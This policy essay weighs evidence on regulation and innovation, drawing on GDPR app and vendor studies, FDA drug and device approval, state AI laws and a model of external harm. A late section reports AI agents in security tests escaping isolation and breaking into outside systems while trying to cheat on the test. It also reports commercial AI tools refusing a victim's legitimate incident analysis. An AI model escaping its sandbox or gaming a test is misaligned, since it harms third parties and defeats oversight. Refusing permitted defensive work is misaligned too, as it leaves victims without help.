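The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps, so the missing apps included many that people would have wanted. Developers cannot tell in advance which apps will succeed, so a cost that halves the number of new apps also nearly halves the number of successes. Janßen and colleagues estimate that in the long run the value consumers get from apps would fall by 32 per cent. The same reasoning could apply to AI products, whose success is also hard to predict.

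Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) instead attributed the disappearance of apps to Google's own removals. Google had announced in December 2017 that it would remove outdated apps, and it was also removing copies and apps without a privacy policy. On one day in March 2018, nearly two months before the law applied, its store lost 116,654 apps. Apple had always removed old apps, and the number of apps in its store held steady that spring.

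The Oxford objection means we can't safely blame the GDPR for most of the lost third of apps, but it weakens the finding about new apps less. Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps also fell by about half on Apple's store by late 2018, which Google's purge can't explain. Something else could have affected both stores, and because the law covers any app with European users, there was no unaffected group for comparison. Still, when the team surveyed 650 German developers, one in eleven said they had chosen not to launch an app they had already developed, and one in seven said they had removed one.

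The GDPR also helped large companies, at least for a while. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) visited more than 27,000 leading websites repeatedly during 2018, appearing as a French user. They recorded which outside companies each site used to show advertisements, count visitors or host videos. When the law took effect, sites dropped some of these vendors and were more likely to keep the biggest. The vendor market became more concentrated, mostly because Google and Facebook gained share.

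| Change from before the GDPR | One week after | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of vendors, all types | −15% | Back to the earlier level |
| Use of vendors, advertising | −24% | −6% |
| Concentration, all types | +17% | Back to the earlier level |
| Concentration, advertising | +25.3% | +6.3% |

The rebound may mean that websites adapted, or that their operators stopped worrying about fines, since regulators issued none in this industry until the end of 2020. Vendor use had been growing for years, so it could return to its old level and still be lower than it would have been without the rules. Johnson and colleagues had no clean control group to measure that gap. They did find that sites with a small share of European users cut more vendors than sites with a large share, a sign that basing fines on worldwide revenue had some effect.

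These studies measure the benefits lost and the costs of compliance, but not the harm that the law prevented, which also belongs in the net-benefit sum. Janßen and colleagues found that apps became less intrusive after the GDPR, partly continuing an earlier trend, and they acknowledge that their calculation omits some of the value of privacy. If many of the missing apps made their money by selling people's locations, losing them could be a net gain. The studies give good reason to expect that a broad and vague rule will reduce the number of new products, but they don't show whether that rule is worth having.

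### Less innovation or different innovation

A rule can also change what people invent. In France, Aghion and colleagues found that the harm was confined to small improvements, with no fall in radical patents, those that later inventors cite heavily or whose text is unusually novel. Their explanation is that a firm that will cross the threshold anyway wants an invention big enough to carry it well past 50 employees. The rules also pushed firms towards inventions that save labour. If a few breakthroughs account for most growth, the loss is smaller than the 5.7 per cent estimate, a caveat the three economists accept.

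In the 1990s, the economist Michael Porter argued that well-designed environmental rules could make companies more competitive by forcing them to find waste. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, see a similar effect in AI. American export controls kept the best chips from Chinese developers, and one of them, DeepSeek, found ways to match leading models at a fraction of the computing cost.

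DeepSeek's success shows that a restricted company can still innovate, but not that the restriction increased innovation overall. Every developer saves money by using fewer chips, so DeepSeek might have found the same methods without the restriction and used them to train a stronger model.

The evidence is firmer that rules create demand for compliance tools. Johnson and colleagues found that the use of privacy-related vendors more than doubled after the GDPR. Bloomberg Law's *We Need to Stop Pretending That AI Regulation Stifles Innovation* (2025), an opinion piece by Ron De Jesus, counts new encryption and consent tools among the benefits of privacy law. De Jesus works for a company that sells consent tools. Such tools cost websites money, and they benefit society only if users end up better protected.

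### Why Europe is behind

Many supporters of light-touch regulation treat Europe's small AI industry as proof that rules hold back innovation. Furman writes that the EU's more extensive AI rules have slowed progress there, and cites an early version of the Jia, Jin and Wagman study. But that study is about the GDPR, and its data end in 2019, two years before the Commission proposed the AI Act. The Act's high-risk duties have not yet taken effect, so they can have held companies back only by making them worry about having to comply later.

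Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, offers another explanation in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024). European start-ups have access to less venture capital. Bankruptcy law in many countries punishes founders who fail, which discourages risky ideas. Europe attracts fewer skilled immigrants than the United States does. And a company that wants to sell across the EU faces many languages and national legal systems, while an American one starts with a single large market. Furman agrees with much of this and lists deeper American capital markets and immigration ahead of regulation.

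Bradford's explanation fits the timing of the gap better. Google, Amazon and Facebook dominated their markets long before 2018, so the GDPR can't be why they are American. But bankruptcy law and language barriers did not suddenly change in May 2018, so they can't explain why European deals fell then. Europe was probably already well behind for the reasons Bradford gives, and the GDPR probably made it somewhat worse. If so, cutting back the AI Act would help European developers a little but leave most of the gap in place.

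Common European rules can even reduce the fragmentation that Bradford describes, by replacing many national laws with one. The GDPR did this only partly, because it is still enforced by national regulators, who interpret it differently and have different levels of staff and funding.

### Fifty states and one federal government

American developers fear the same fragmentation at home. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, argued at a 2025 conference that differing state laws burden small businesses most, because they may lack the money to comply with all of them. He proposed a national standard or exemptions for small businesses, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation* (2025).

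The cost of a patchwork of laws depends on whether they conflict or merely overlap. The three frontier laws so far mostly overlap. For example, their deadlines for reporting a critical safety incident differ, but a developer that always reports within 72 hours meets all three. Its costs are therefore roughly those of complying with the strictest law, plus some extra paperwork. A true conflict, in which one state requires what another forbids, would cost far more because the company would need two versions of its product. Laws on how businesses use AI in hiring, lending or health care vary more than the frontier laws do, and they apply to many more small firms.

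Some of these broader rules have official cost estimates. California's privacy agency estimated in 2024 that its draft rules on automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits would cost businesses about $3.5 billion in the first year. After the agency narrowed the draft in 2025, its estimate fell by almost two thirds, to about $1.2 billion. The cost therefore depends heavily on how the rules are drafted, particularly on which everyday software counts as automated decision-making.

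The federal government could end the patchwork through pre-emption, which means overriding state law. It has not done so. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes a year of attempts, none of which produced a statute:

- Trump's order of December 2025 created a task force to sue states over their AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money.
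- In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- In July the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, sought comment on a statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to do this. No court has settled the question. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law based on consumer notices before any judge had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI.

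The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the three frontier laws. States could still protect children and regulate businesses that use AI. A June draft from the same two members would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

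In November Trahan proposed a "floor" instead, which would let stricter state laws stand. Democrats take control of the House in January, which improves its chances. A floor would cut costs much less than a federal ceiling, because developers would have to meet the federal duties and whatever California or Illinois adds, rather than a single set.

### Do large firms want regulation?

If fixed costs hurt small rivals most, a large company might welcome a costly rule. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Furman's example is the certificate-of-need law, under which an American hospital must prove that a community needs a new facility before building one. Furman adds that large technology companies' enthusiasm for regulation "should raise red flags".

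The suspicion had some basis in 2023. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the US Senate that May that a new agency should license the most capable models. Licensing could have protected OpenAI's lead, although Altman also wanted to exempt smaller developers. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* reported that most of the big American AI companies agreed that November to let governments test their models before release, but the agreement was not binding.

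Most large companies fought binding rules when lawmakers proposed them. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. In 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws, and Altman told the Senate that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". Musk supported SB 1047, but xAI later sued over Colorado's law.

Anthropic fits the capture theory best, because in 2025 it endorsed SB 53, which required mostly what Anthropic already did and so would have cost careless rivals more. But those rivals were companies such as Meta and Google, since start-ups fall below the revenue threshold for the law's main duties. A company that wanted to keep start-ups out would have asked for a lower threshold.

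The lobbying record therefore counts against the idea that large AI companies are behind today's rules. But their motives matter less than who pays to comply. Google and Facebook gained market share when the GDPR took effect, and would have done so whether or not they had wanted the law. An AI rule with high fixed costs and no exemption would probably also help large developers gain market share, even if they had all lobbied against it.

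## What approval before sale has done for medicines and medical devices

Hardly any AI developer has needed government permission to release a general-purpose model, so evidence on approval has to come from other industries. Medicine has the longest record. American drug makers have needed clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) since 1938, and makers of the riskier medical devices since 1976. Economists have studied what happened when the rules became tighter or looser.

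### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator deciding whether to approve a product can make two mistakes. Wrongful approval, which statisticians usually call a type I error, is approving a useless or harmful product. Wrongful refusal, a type II error, is keeping a good product from people who need it. Wrongful refusal can be temporary, as when approval is needlessly delayed, or permanent, as when the maker of a good product gives up because approval costs too much.

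With a fixed amount of evidence, a regulator can approve fewer bad drugs only by rejecting more good ones, and vice versa. A regulator who rejected every drug would never approve a bad one, but would also keep every good one from patients. More testing can reduce both mistakes, but it takes time and money.

The victims of wrongful approval are easy to identify. Thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in Europe in the 1950s, caused severe deformities in thousands of babies, and newspapers could print their photographs. A patient who dies because a drug came two years late usually doesn't know that a rule contributed. If nobody developed the drug, there is no product to show what was lost. The Mercatus Center's *Maze of FDA Regulations Slows Medical Innovation to a Crawl* makes the same complaint about devices. Officials therefore have more to fear from a bad approval than from a slow one.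 The exception is when patients know what they are waiting for, as in 1988, when AIDS activists protested outside the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs.

### The 1962 drug law

Under the 1938 law, a company had to show only that a new drug was safe, and could start selling it after 60 days unless the FDA objected. After thalidomide, Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962, which required companies to prove that a drug worked, gave the FDA control over trials in people, and ended automatic approval after 60 days.

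New drugs then became much rarer. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, by Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, counts 233 new chemical entities (drugs based on a compound not sold before) in the United States from 1957 to 1961, and 76 from 1967 to 1971.

In 1973 Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, published the best-known study of the law. He built a model in which the number of new drugs follows the demand for medicine, fitted it to the years before the law, and used it to predict how many drugs would have appeared without the law. Fewer appeared than the model predicted, and he attributed the whole shortfall to the law. He then compared the value of the missing drugs with what consumers saved by not buying useless ones. According to the Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the same university, he found a net loss similar to a tax of 5 to 10 per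 cent on all prescriptions.

Peltzman's estimate of the loss is large partly because he found few bad drugs for the law to remove. Expert ratings suggested that under 10 per cent of new drugs were ineffective, both before and after 1962. But the experts often rated pre-1962 drugs without evidence from the kind of trials that the law later required.

The weakest step in the argument is blaming the law for the whole shortfall. Thalidomide would probably have made doctors and drug companies more cautious even without the law, the easy discoveries of the 1950s may have run out, and better safety science made testing more expensive. Grabowski and colleagues therefore compared the United States with Britain, which introduced safety reviews in 1963 but did not require proof that a drug worked until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs discovered per dollar of research fell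 about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain.

If Britain shows what would have happened without the American law, the law roughly halved the number of new drugs per research dollar. Using regressions, Grabowski and colleagues similarly estimate that it multiplied the cost of a new drug by 1.8 to 2.3. They chose assumptions that would understate the effect, since British rules also became stricter. However, they had only two years of British figures from before the change, so one unusual year could shift the result. Peltzman probably overstated the law's harm, but the harm was still large.

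Charles Hooper and David Henderson, quoted in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, go further and call the law a bigger tragedy than the drug. They have a point about the law's logic, since thalidomide's problem was safety and the FDA had already kept it off the American market under the 1938 law. But nobody can count the lives lost without knowing how many of the missing drugs would have saved lives, and drugs that were never developed can't be tested in trials.

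The cost of a delay also varies greatly between products. Casey Mulligan, another Chicago economist, estimates that a half-year delay in approving COVID-19 vaccines cost the United States about a trillion dollars, even though the FDA had sped up its process. The same delay to a tenth drug for high blood pressure would cost very little.

### How much proof to require

If the harm from approving an ineffective drug or rejecting an effective one differs between diseases, the standard of proof should differ too. By convention, drug trials are designed so that an ineffective drug has a 2.5 per cent chance of passing. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) instead estimated the harm from each mistake, using American data on the death and disability that each disease causes, and calculated the threshold that would minimise the expected harm.

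The best threshold was between 23.9 and 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and has no good treatment. That is about ten times looser than the convention. The best threshold for prostate cancer, which is usually much less deadly, was stricter than the convention, at between 1.2 and 1.5 per cent. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), an earlier version of the paper, gave 16.6 per cent for cirrhosis of the liver and 8.1 per cent for heart disease caused by high blood pressure.

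By this reckoning the FDA is too strict about some diseases and too lenient about others, so neither stricter nor lighter rules would suit the whole agency. But at a threshold as loose as 25 per cent, one in four useless drugs would pass, and doctors would learn much less from a drug's approval.

### When testing increases sales

Testing imposes costs on companies and keeps bad products out, but it can also help good products sell. Suppose half of the diagnostic tools on the market are good and half are bad, and a clinic can't tell them apart. A good tool is worth 100 dollars to the clinic and a bad one does 80 dollars of damage, so a tool chosen at random is worth 10 dollars on average. If each tool costs 20 dollars, the clinic buys none. If a reliable test identifies the good tools, the clinic buys one and comes out 80 dollars ahead, and only the makers of good tools earn anything.

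The best evidence that this happens in practice comes from coronary stents, small mesh tubes that hold open a blocked heart artery. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) studied stent use from 2004 to 2013. Europe required makers to show that a stent was safe. The United States also required them to show that it worked, which often meant a large randomised trial.

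European doctors could choose from an average of 39 stents, and American doctors from 11. Stents that reached both markets arrived in the United States an average of ten months later. But Europeans knew less about the stents they were using. Just 20 per cent of the stents sold only in Europe had a published trial, compared with 85 per cent of the FDA-approved ones. The trials of the Europe-only stents were also smaller, with an average of 280 patients compared with 1,313.

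Many stents were already on sale in Europe while their makers ran the American trials, so European doctors learned from the results. Use of those stents in Europe rose and became less erratic. Use of stents without an American trial did neither, although doctors had been about equally unsure of both groups at the start. Doctors learned practically nothing from ordinary use, because nobody systematically linked each stent to the patient's later outcome.

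Grennan and Town then built a model of the market to estimate what different amounts of testing would do.

| Testing before sale | Cases in which doctors use a stent | Average shortfall in value of the chosen stent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | $1,096 |
| European requirements | 24.0% | $560 |
| European requirements plus 18 months of trials | 29.0% | $292 |

The top row is the least certain, because no market in the data went without testing. In the model, the best policy added 16 or 17 months of trials to the European requirements and raised the total gain to patients and companies by about 4 to 6 per cent. American policy was statistically indistinguishable from the best one. Europe also benefited from tests that the United States required and it did not, and would have lost 6.4 per cent of its total gain if the United States had dropped them.

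In the model, a company's extra profit from these trials often doesn't cover their cost, because much of the benefit goes to patients. This weakens the argument that companies would run them voluntarily if they increased sales. Supporters of light rules have a better argument in the study's estimates of learning after sale. If tracking patients could provide as much information as trials do, at no extra cost, the gain would be 15 to 18 per cent, far more than from longer trials alone.

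AI buyers may not behave like heart doctors. An independent trial would probably have exposed the flaws in Epic's sepsis tool before hospitals relied on it, but hundreds of millions of people started using chatbots without official certification. A law firm can test a model on old cases in an afternoon, whereas a doctor has no such quick way to test a stent.

Certification therefore seems most likely to increase the use of AI where buyers can't easily tell whether it worked, as in diagnosis or hiring. A direct test would compare hospitals' purchases of similar AI tools before and after the publication of an independent trial of some of them. Without such evidence, the claim that approval would increase AI use rests mainly on the analogy with stents. Better-informed buyers also would not by themselves prevent harm to other people.

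### Moving devices to a lighter class

*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) examines invention itself, whereas the stent study takes existing inventions as given. The FDA puts the riskiest devices in Class III, where makers generally need approval based on clinical evidence, at an average cost of $75 million. Makers of Class II devices usually have to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which costs $24 million on average and delays the sale by ten months. Makers of Class I devices generally only have to register.

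Between 1980 and 2015, the FDA moved some types of medical device into less strictly regulated classes. Rogers compared them with similar types that stayed in their original class.

| | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Patent filings | Up by at least 140% | Up by about 62%, but not significant in the preferred comparison |
| New firms entering | Up by 600%, from a very low base | Up by 72% |
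| Price of procedures using the device | No clear change | Down by 32% |
| Hospitalisations linked to the device | Possible increase | Down by 61–71% |

The 600 per cent increase is from a low base, as it means going from about one new firm per decade for each device type to about seven. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if approval works as a fixed cost. After a move from Class III to Class II, the firms with the least experience of the FDA submitted about 850 per cent more new devices, and the most experienced submitted about 50 per cent more.

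The fall in injuries after the move to Class I is surprising, and Rogers attributes it to lawsuits. FDA clearance had given many Class II makers a legal defence when patients sued, and they lost it when clearance was no longer required. Large companies, which had the most to lose in court, improved safety more than small ones. In 2015 the FDA deregulated another group of devices whose makers had already lost this defence, and safety did not change. So the gain seems to come from replacing a weak review with a stronger threat of damages, rather than from deregulation itself.

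The move from Class III to Class II is closer to what a supporter of light AI rules would propose, and its safety record is less reassuring. It covers only 12 device types. Most comparisons show no significant change in serious harm, but the one Rogers prefers suggests that hospitalisations rose. In *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, which discusses an earlier version of Rogers's paper, Matthew Fiedler of the Brookings Institution called these results mixed and somewhat noisy.

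The FDA also chose device types that it had reason to think were low-risk for their class, usually after decades of use. Rogers estimates that moving a type of device from Class III to Class II stops making safety worse once the type is about 30 years old. For a move from Class II to Class I, the figure is about 63 years. Those ages are rough, since they come from fitting a straight line to scattered results. But they suggest that approval is most useful for new technology, which would include today's months-old frontier models, and that regulators should relax it as they learn how products fail.

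### Precaution and innovation

People who worry most about wrongful approval tend to appeal to the precautionary principle. Since 2013, industry groups in Europe have responded with an "innovation principle", under which EU institutions must fully assess and address how any new rule would affect innovation. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, argues that the weak forms of the two principles are compatible, because both require regulators to consider the harm from wrongful rejection as well as wrongful approval.

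The argument starts by fixing a particular restriction, since the cost of a mistaken ban differs from the cost of a mistaken warning label. The regulator then estimates what it would cost to restrict a harmless product and to allow a harmful one. In the simplest case, where no test can tell the two apart, let p be the probability that the product is harmful, H the loss from allowing a harmful one, and B the loss from blocking a harmless one. Then:

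**Restrict if p × H > (1 − p) × B**

If a mistaken release would be nine times as bad as a mistaken block, the regulator should restrict once the probability of harm passes 10 per cent. The threshold rises to 90 per cent if a mistaken block would be nine times as bad. The same rule can therefore look like precaution or like support for innovation, depending on which mistake is worse.

When tests can distinguish harmful products from harmless ones, regulators can also take a middle course by waiting and monitoring. Kaivanto includes regulatory sandboxes in this category. In a sandbox, a company tries out a product under supervision for a limited time and on a limited scale, which limits the harm a mistake can do while the company and the regulator learn.

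The strong forms of the principles do conflict, because each rules out one kind of loss, however large the benefit on the other side. Kaivanto counts a think tank's version of the innovation principle, which borrows from Thierer's permissionless innovation, among these strong forms. That seems unfair to Thierer, who accepts some restrictions.

Kaivanto is right that a regulator can follow both weak principles at once, but two people who take both kinds of mistake into account can still disagree about p, H and B. Kaivanto expects interest groups to fight over these numbers. The problem is worse for a general-purpose model, because its uses are so open-ended that nobody can list them all or estimate how bad a mistake would be in each. Kaivanto concludes that the method works for specific applications of such a model but not for the model itself.

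### From a drug to a general-purpose model

Drug approval is hard to copy for general-purpose AI models. A drug trial tests a specific claim, such as that a certain dose reduces heart attacks in a certain group of patients. A general-purpose model writes software, answers medical questions and drafts contracts, and no single measure covers all three. Developers also replace their models every few months. If a regulator required a 17-month trial, several newer models would be ready before it ended, and the approval would apply to a model that few people still wanted.

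In Grennan and Town's model, these differences affect how much testing is best. If trials were only a fifth as informative as they are for stents, the best policy would add at most one month of testing to the European requirements. If doctors were twice as uncertain about the quality of new stents, it would add 18 or 19 months, and the gains would roughly double. General-purpose AI probably has both weaker tests and more uncertainty, so we can't infer from the stent result whether it needs more testing or less. In a post for the LSE, Grennan and Town advise care in extending their results beyond stents.

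Better tests would help in either case. If trials were five times as informative, the model's best policy would add only 9 to 11 months and produce two to three times the gain. So governments that want quick approval have a good reason to fund research on testing.

The analogy works much better for AI with a defined use. For example, a program that checks X-rays for one disease has a measurable result. *Certified Safe* (2024) reports that the FDA had authorised more than 800 devices that use AI by May 2024. It also urges governments to consider approval for frontier models, but lists groundwork they should pursue first.

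Another reason not to apply this evidence directly to frontier AI is that it mostly concerns the effect of requiring proof that a product works. The 1962 law mainly added that requirement to an existing safety review for drugs, and the stent study compares two regions with the same safety standard. Approval for frontier models would probably assess danger rather than usefulness, which users can often judge for themselves. A closer precedent is the 1938 law, which required a safety review with a 60-day deadline. Companies introduced those 233 new drugs between 1957 and 1961 under that law, so a safety review with a deadline can coexist with rapid innovation. None of these studies measures how many more drugs companies would have introduced without any review.

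## How risk moves from developers to the public

A developer that had to pay for all the damage its AI caused would have good reason to be careful even without safety rules. When other people bear part of the damage, the developer will tend to spend less on safety than would be best for everyone.

### A model of external harm

Suppose a firm spends x million dollars on safety before launching a product. An accident would cost 10 billion dollars, and its probability is 0.1 × exp(−x/10). With no safety spending the chance of an accident is 10 per cent, and each extra 10 million dollars cuts it by about 63 per cent. In millions of dollars:

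**Total cost = x + 1,000 × exp(−x/10)**

The first term is spending on safety and the second is expected harm. Their sum is lowest when the last million spent on safety prevents one million of expected harm. This happens at x = 46, where 10 million of expected harm remains and the total is 56 million.

Now suppose the firm bears only a tenth of the harm, and the rest falls on people who neither make nor buy the product. The firm stops spending on safety at x = 23, because beyond that point another million would save it less than a million. The expected harm is then 100 million, of which 90 million falls on others, and the total cost is 123 million.

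| Share of the harm the firm bears | Spending on safety ($m) | Expected harm to others ($m) | Total cost ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 46 | 0 | 56 |
| Half | 39 | 10 | 59 |
| A tenth | 23 | 90 | 123 |
| A hundredth | 0 | 990 | 1,000 |

For the firm that bears a tenth, a rule requiring x = 46 saves 67 million overall, because it costs the firm 14 million more but spares everyone else 81 million. The regulator doesn't need to be precise, since any requirement between 23 million and about 123 million lowers the total. A regulator aiming for 46 million could require twice as much and still do some good, but a requirement above about 123 million is worse than no rule.

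Opponents of light rules are therefore right that a firm can rationally leave large risks with other people, but self-interest can prevent much of the harm, as supporters argue. A firm that bears a tenth of the harm still removes nine tenths of it, and if the firm bears half, even a perfect rule saves only 3 million dollars. If the product is worth 2 billion dollars a year to its users, a rule that delayed it by more than 12 days would cost more than the 67 million it saves.

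A rule can also stop a firm from launching a product that would benefit society on balance. Suppose a product would bring society 200 million dollars in benefits before costs, but the firm can earn only 40 million from it. Without a rule, the firm's safety spending and its share of the harm come to 33 million, so it launches the product, and society gains 77 million after all costs. With the rule, the firm's costs rise to 47 million, which is more than it can earn, so it drops the product.

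In *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, Bryan and Teodoridis (2024) stress this gap between what an invention is worth and what its inventor earns. They also doubt that regulators know which precautions work. The first draft of the EU's AI Act, in 2021, was more than 100 pages long but did not mention large language models. By 1962, the US Atomic Energy Commission had decided to accept only "proven reactor concepts", which helped lock the industry into a design that experts even then did not consider the safest or most efficient. Bryan and Teodoridis conclude that rules set in advance suit only harms that are specific, foreseeable and preventable.

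### Agents that entered other companies' systems

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit security flaws. AI agents running on those models escaped an environment meant to isolate them from the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were trying to cheat on the test, and no human told them to.

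In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations in six of them. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. In the most serious case, a model reached several hundred rows of a company's real data.

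A rule requiring approval before release would not have prevented any of this, because it all happened during testing. Lawfare, a website on national security law, pointed out that the government had already asked OpenAI to delay the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. A rule requiring more tests of dangerous abilities could increase this risk unless it also required developers to isolate and monitor the tests.

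Hugging Face had to investigate the intrusion into its own servers, and safeguards meant to protect the public made that work harder. Commercial AI tools refused to analyse the attacker's code because they couldn't distinguish a victim from an attacker, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. Hugging Face instead used an open Chinese model to review more than 17,000 actions.

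Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing power, according to Ticong's *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute* (2026). The request was for help with future cyber defence, so the sum is a poor measure of the damage. OpenAI's investigation used $4 million to $15 million of computing, according to estimates in Forlini's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026). Outsiders can't calculate OpenAI's share of the cost without a figure for Hugging Face's losses, but it was probably well above the one-tenth share in the model.

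Existing law may cover these incidents, but the courts have not settled how. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intent, and *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) asks whether a company could be liable under it when an autonomous agent did the hacking. Legal experts interviewed for the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* think victims are more likely to sue for negligence, for which they would have to show that the developer failed to take precautions against a foreseeable harm. Each new incident makes the next one easier to foresee. Britain's hacking law dates from 1990 and may not cover the negligent or reckless release of a harmful system, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya in *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*.

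Plaintiffs are in a stronger position in California, where a law that Governor Newsom signed in 2025 prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own, as Lotz (2026) notes in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. Lotz describes a suit in which a public-interest group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, accuses OpenAI of "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making" and asks for an injunction.

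California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November for unfair business practices and public nuisance. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up any profits from the risky practices, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found.

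These suits give supporters of light-touch regulation some evidence that a state can act without new AI-specific duties. But Bonta filed four months after the intrusion, and a court could take years to decide whether nuisance law applies.

The EU has AI-specific powers but is also finding them hard to use. Its AI Office requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic after judging their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Euronews reporting summarised in *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act applies, because it exempts research and testing before a model's release. The EU was still assessing the companies' replies on 6 December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

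Developers can now foresee that an agent might escape from a test, even if this was hard to foresee before July, and they know several ways to make an escape less likely. A narrow duty to contain and monitor such tests would therefore seem to meet even Bryan and Teodoridis's demanding standard for rules made in advance.

### Fraud, cyberattacks and voting information

When criminals use AI, the developer usually bears even less of the harm. In 2024 fraudsters used fake video of executives to trick an employee of the engineering firm Arup into sending them about $25 million. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. That November it reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used the same product to target about 30 organisations and had broken into a few.

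The victims bore the losses in each of these cases. Fraud and hacking are already crimes, but the attackers are often abroad and hard to catch. British banks must refund up to £85,000 to many customers whom fraudsters trick into sending money. American banks generally have no such duty when the customer made the payment. Neither arrangement requires the AI developer to cover the loss.

Stricter rules for developers would prevent only part of the fraud committed with AI, and nobody has a good estimate of how much. Criminals defrauded people before they had AI, and many could switch to an open model if a developer restricted its own.

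A smaller risk is that a chatbot gives someone the wrong voter registration deadline or polling place. The harm depends on how many people act on such answers and how often they would have found the right one without a chatbot.

A voter who misses a deadline because a chatbot gave a wrong answer loses their vote, and the election result reflects the public's choices slightly less accurately. Nobody compensates the voter or the public. Many American states ban knowingly deceiving voters about an election, but a chatbot's mistake is unlikely to count as knowing deception.

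### Why nobody knows the total

In these cases, most of what outsiders know comes from the companies themselves. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. A coalition of state attorneys general demanded more information from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California alleges that OpenAI then answered its subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted documents (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

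The published counts also measure different things. Madison Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, an Axios report, gives by far the largest.

| Figure | Who reported it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 141,006 test runs | Anthropic | Runs in which a model entered an outside organisation's systems |
| More than 80 | California, citing OpenAI officials | Times OpenAI lost control of agents during testing |
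| 1.5% of test runs | Anthropic, on its model Opus 5.5 | Attempts to escape from a test that the model couldn't otherwise solve |
| Tens of thousands | Unnamed sources of Mills | Any behaviour that outside evaluators would consider problematic |

Most of the incidents in the last figure are not known to have caused real-world harm, and some come from tests in which the companies were trying to make their models misbehave. Developers also run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so even a low rate of misbehaviour produces a large count. AI agents have no agreed safety measure equivalent to Waymo's crashes per mile.

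Public databases can obscure when AI incidents happened. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, is dated September, but the intrusions it describes took place between April and July. Anyone who counts incidents by entry date would mistake September's publicity for a rise in incidents that month.

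Many harms never produce an incident. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) sorts AI harms into six groups: misinformation, biased decisions, loss of privacy, economic harm from automation, security threats and psychological harm. Unlike a security breach, a gradual loss of trust in the news or a slow fall in wages has no specific date or victim. Kolt (2024) argues that developers have little incentive to prevent such diffuse harms because they don't bear the consequences. If so, incident counts miss many of the harms that developers have least reason to prevent.

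In *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement* (November 2026), Burcu Esmer of the Wharton School and Bugra Ozel of the University of Texas propose a standardised, independently verified system for tracking AI's harms. As the title suggests, they think the debate over how fast AI should develop has crowded out a more useful one about measurement.

Verification matters because a company that searches hard for incidents will look worse than one that doesn't. Anthropic found its three incidents by reviewing 141,006 runs. A developer that checked no runs could truthfully report that it knew of no incidents. A useful reporting system would have to record how many runs each company examined and let an outsider check a sample. It would also have to address the use of disclosures in lawsuits. California's complaint against OpenAI cites the company's own disclosures as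 evidence, which gives other companies a reason to disclose less. American aviation regulators handle a similar problem by waiving penalties for many accidental violations that pilots promptly report.

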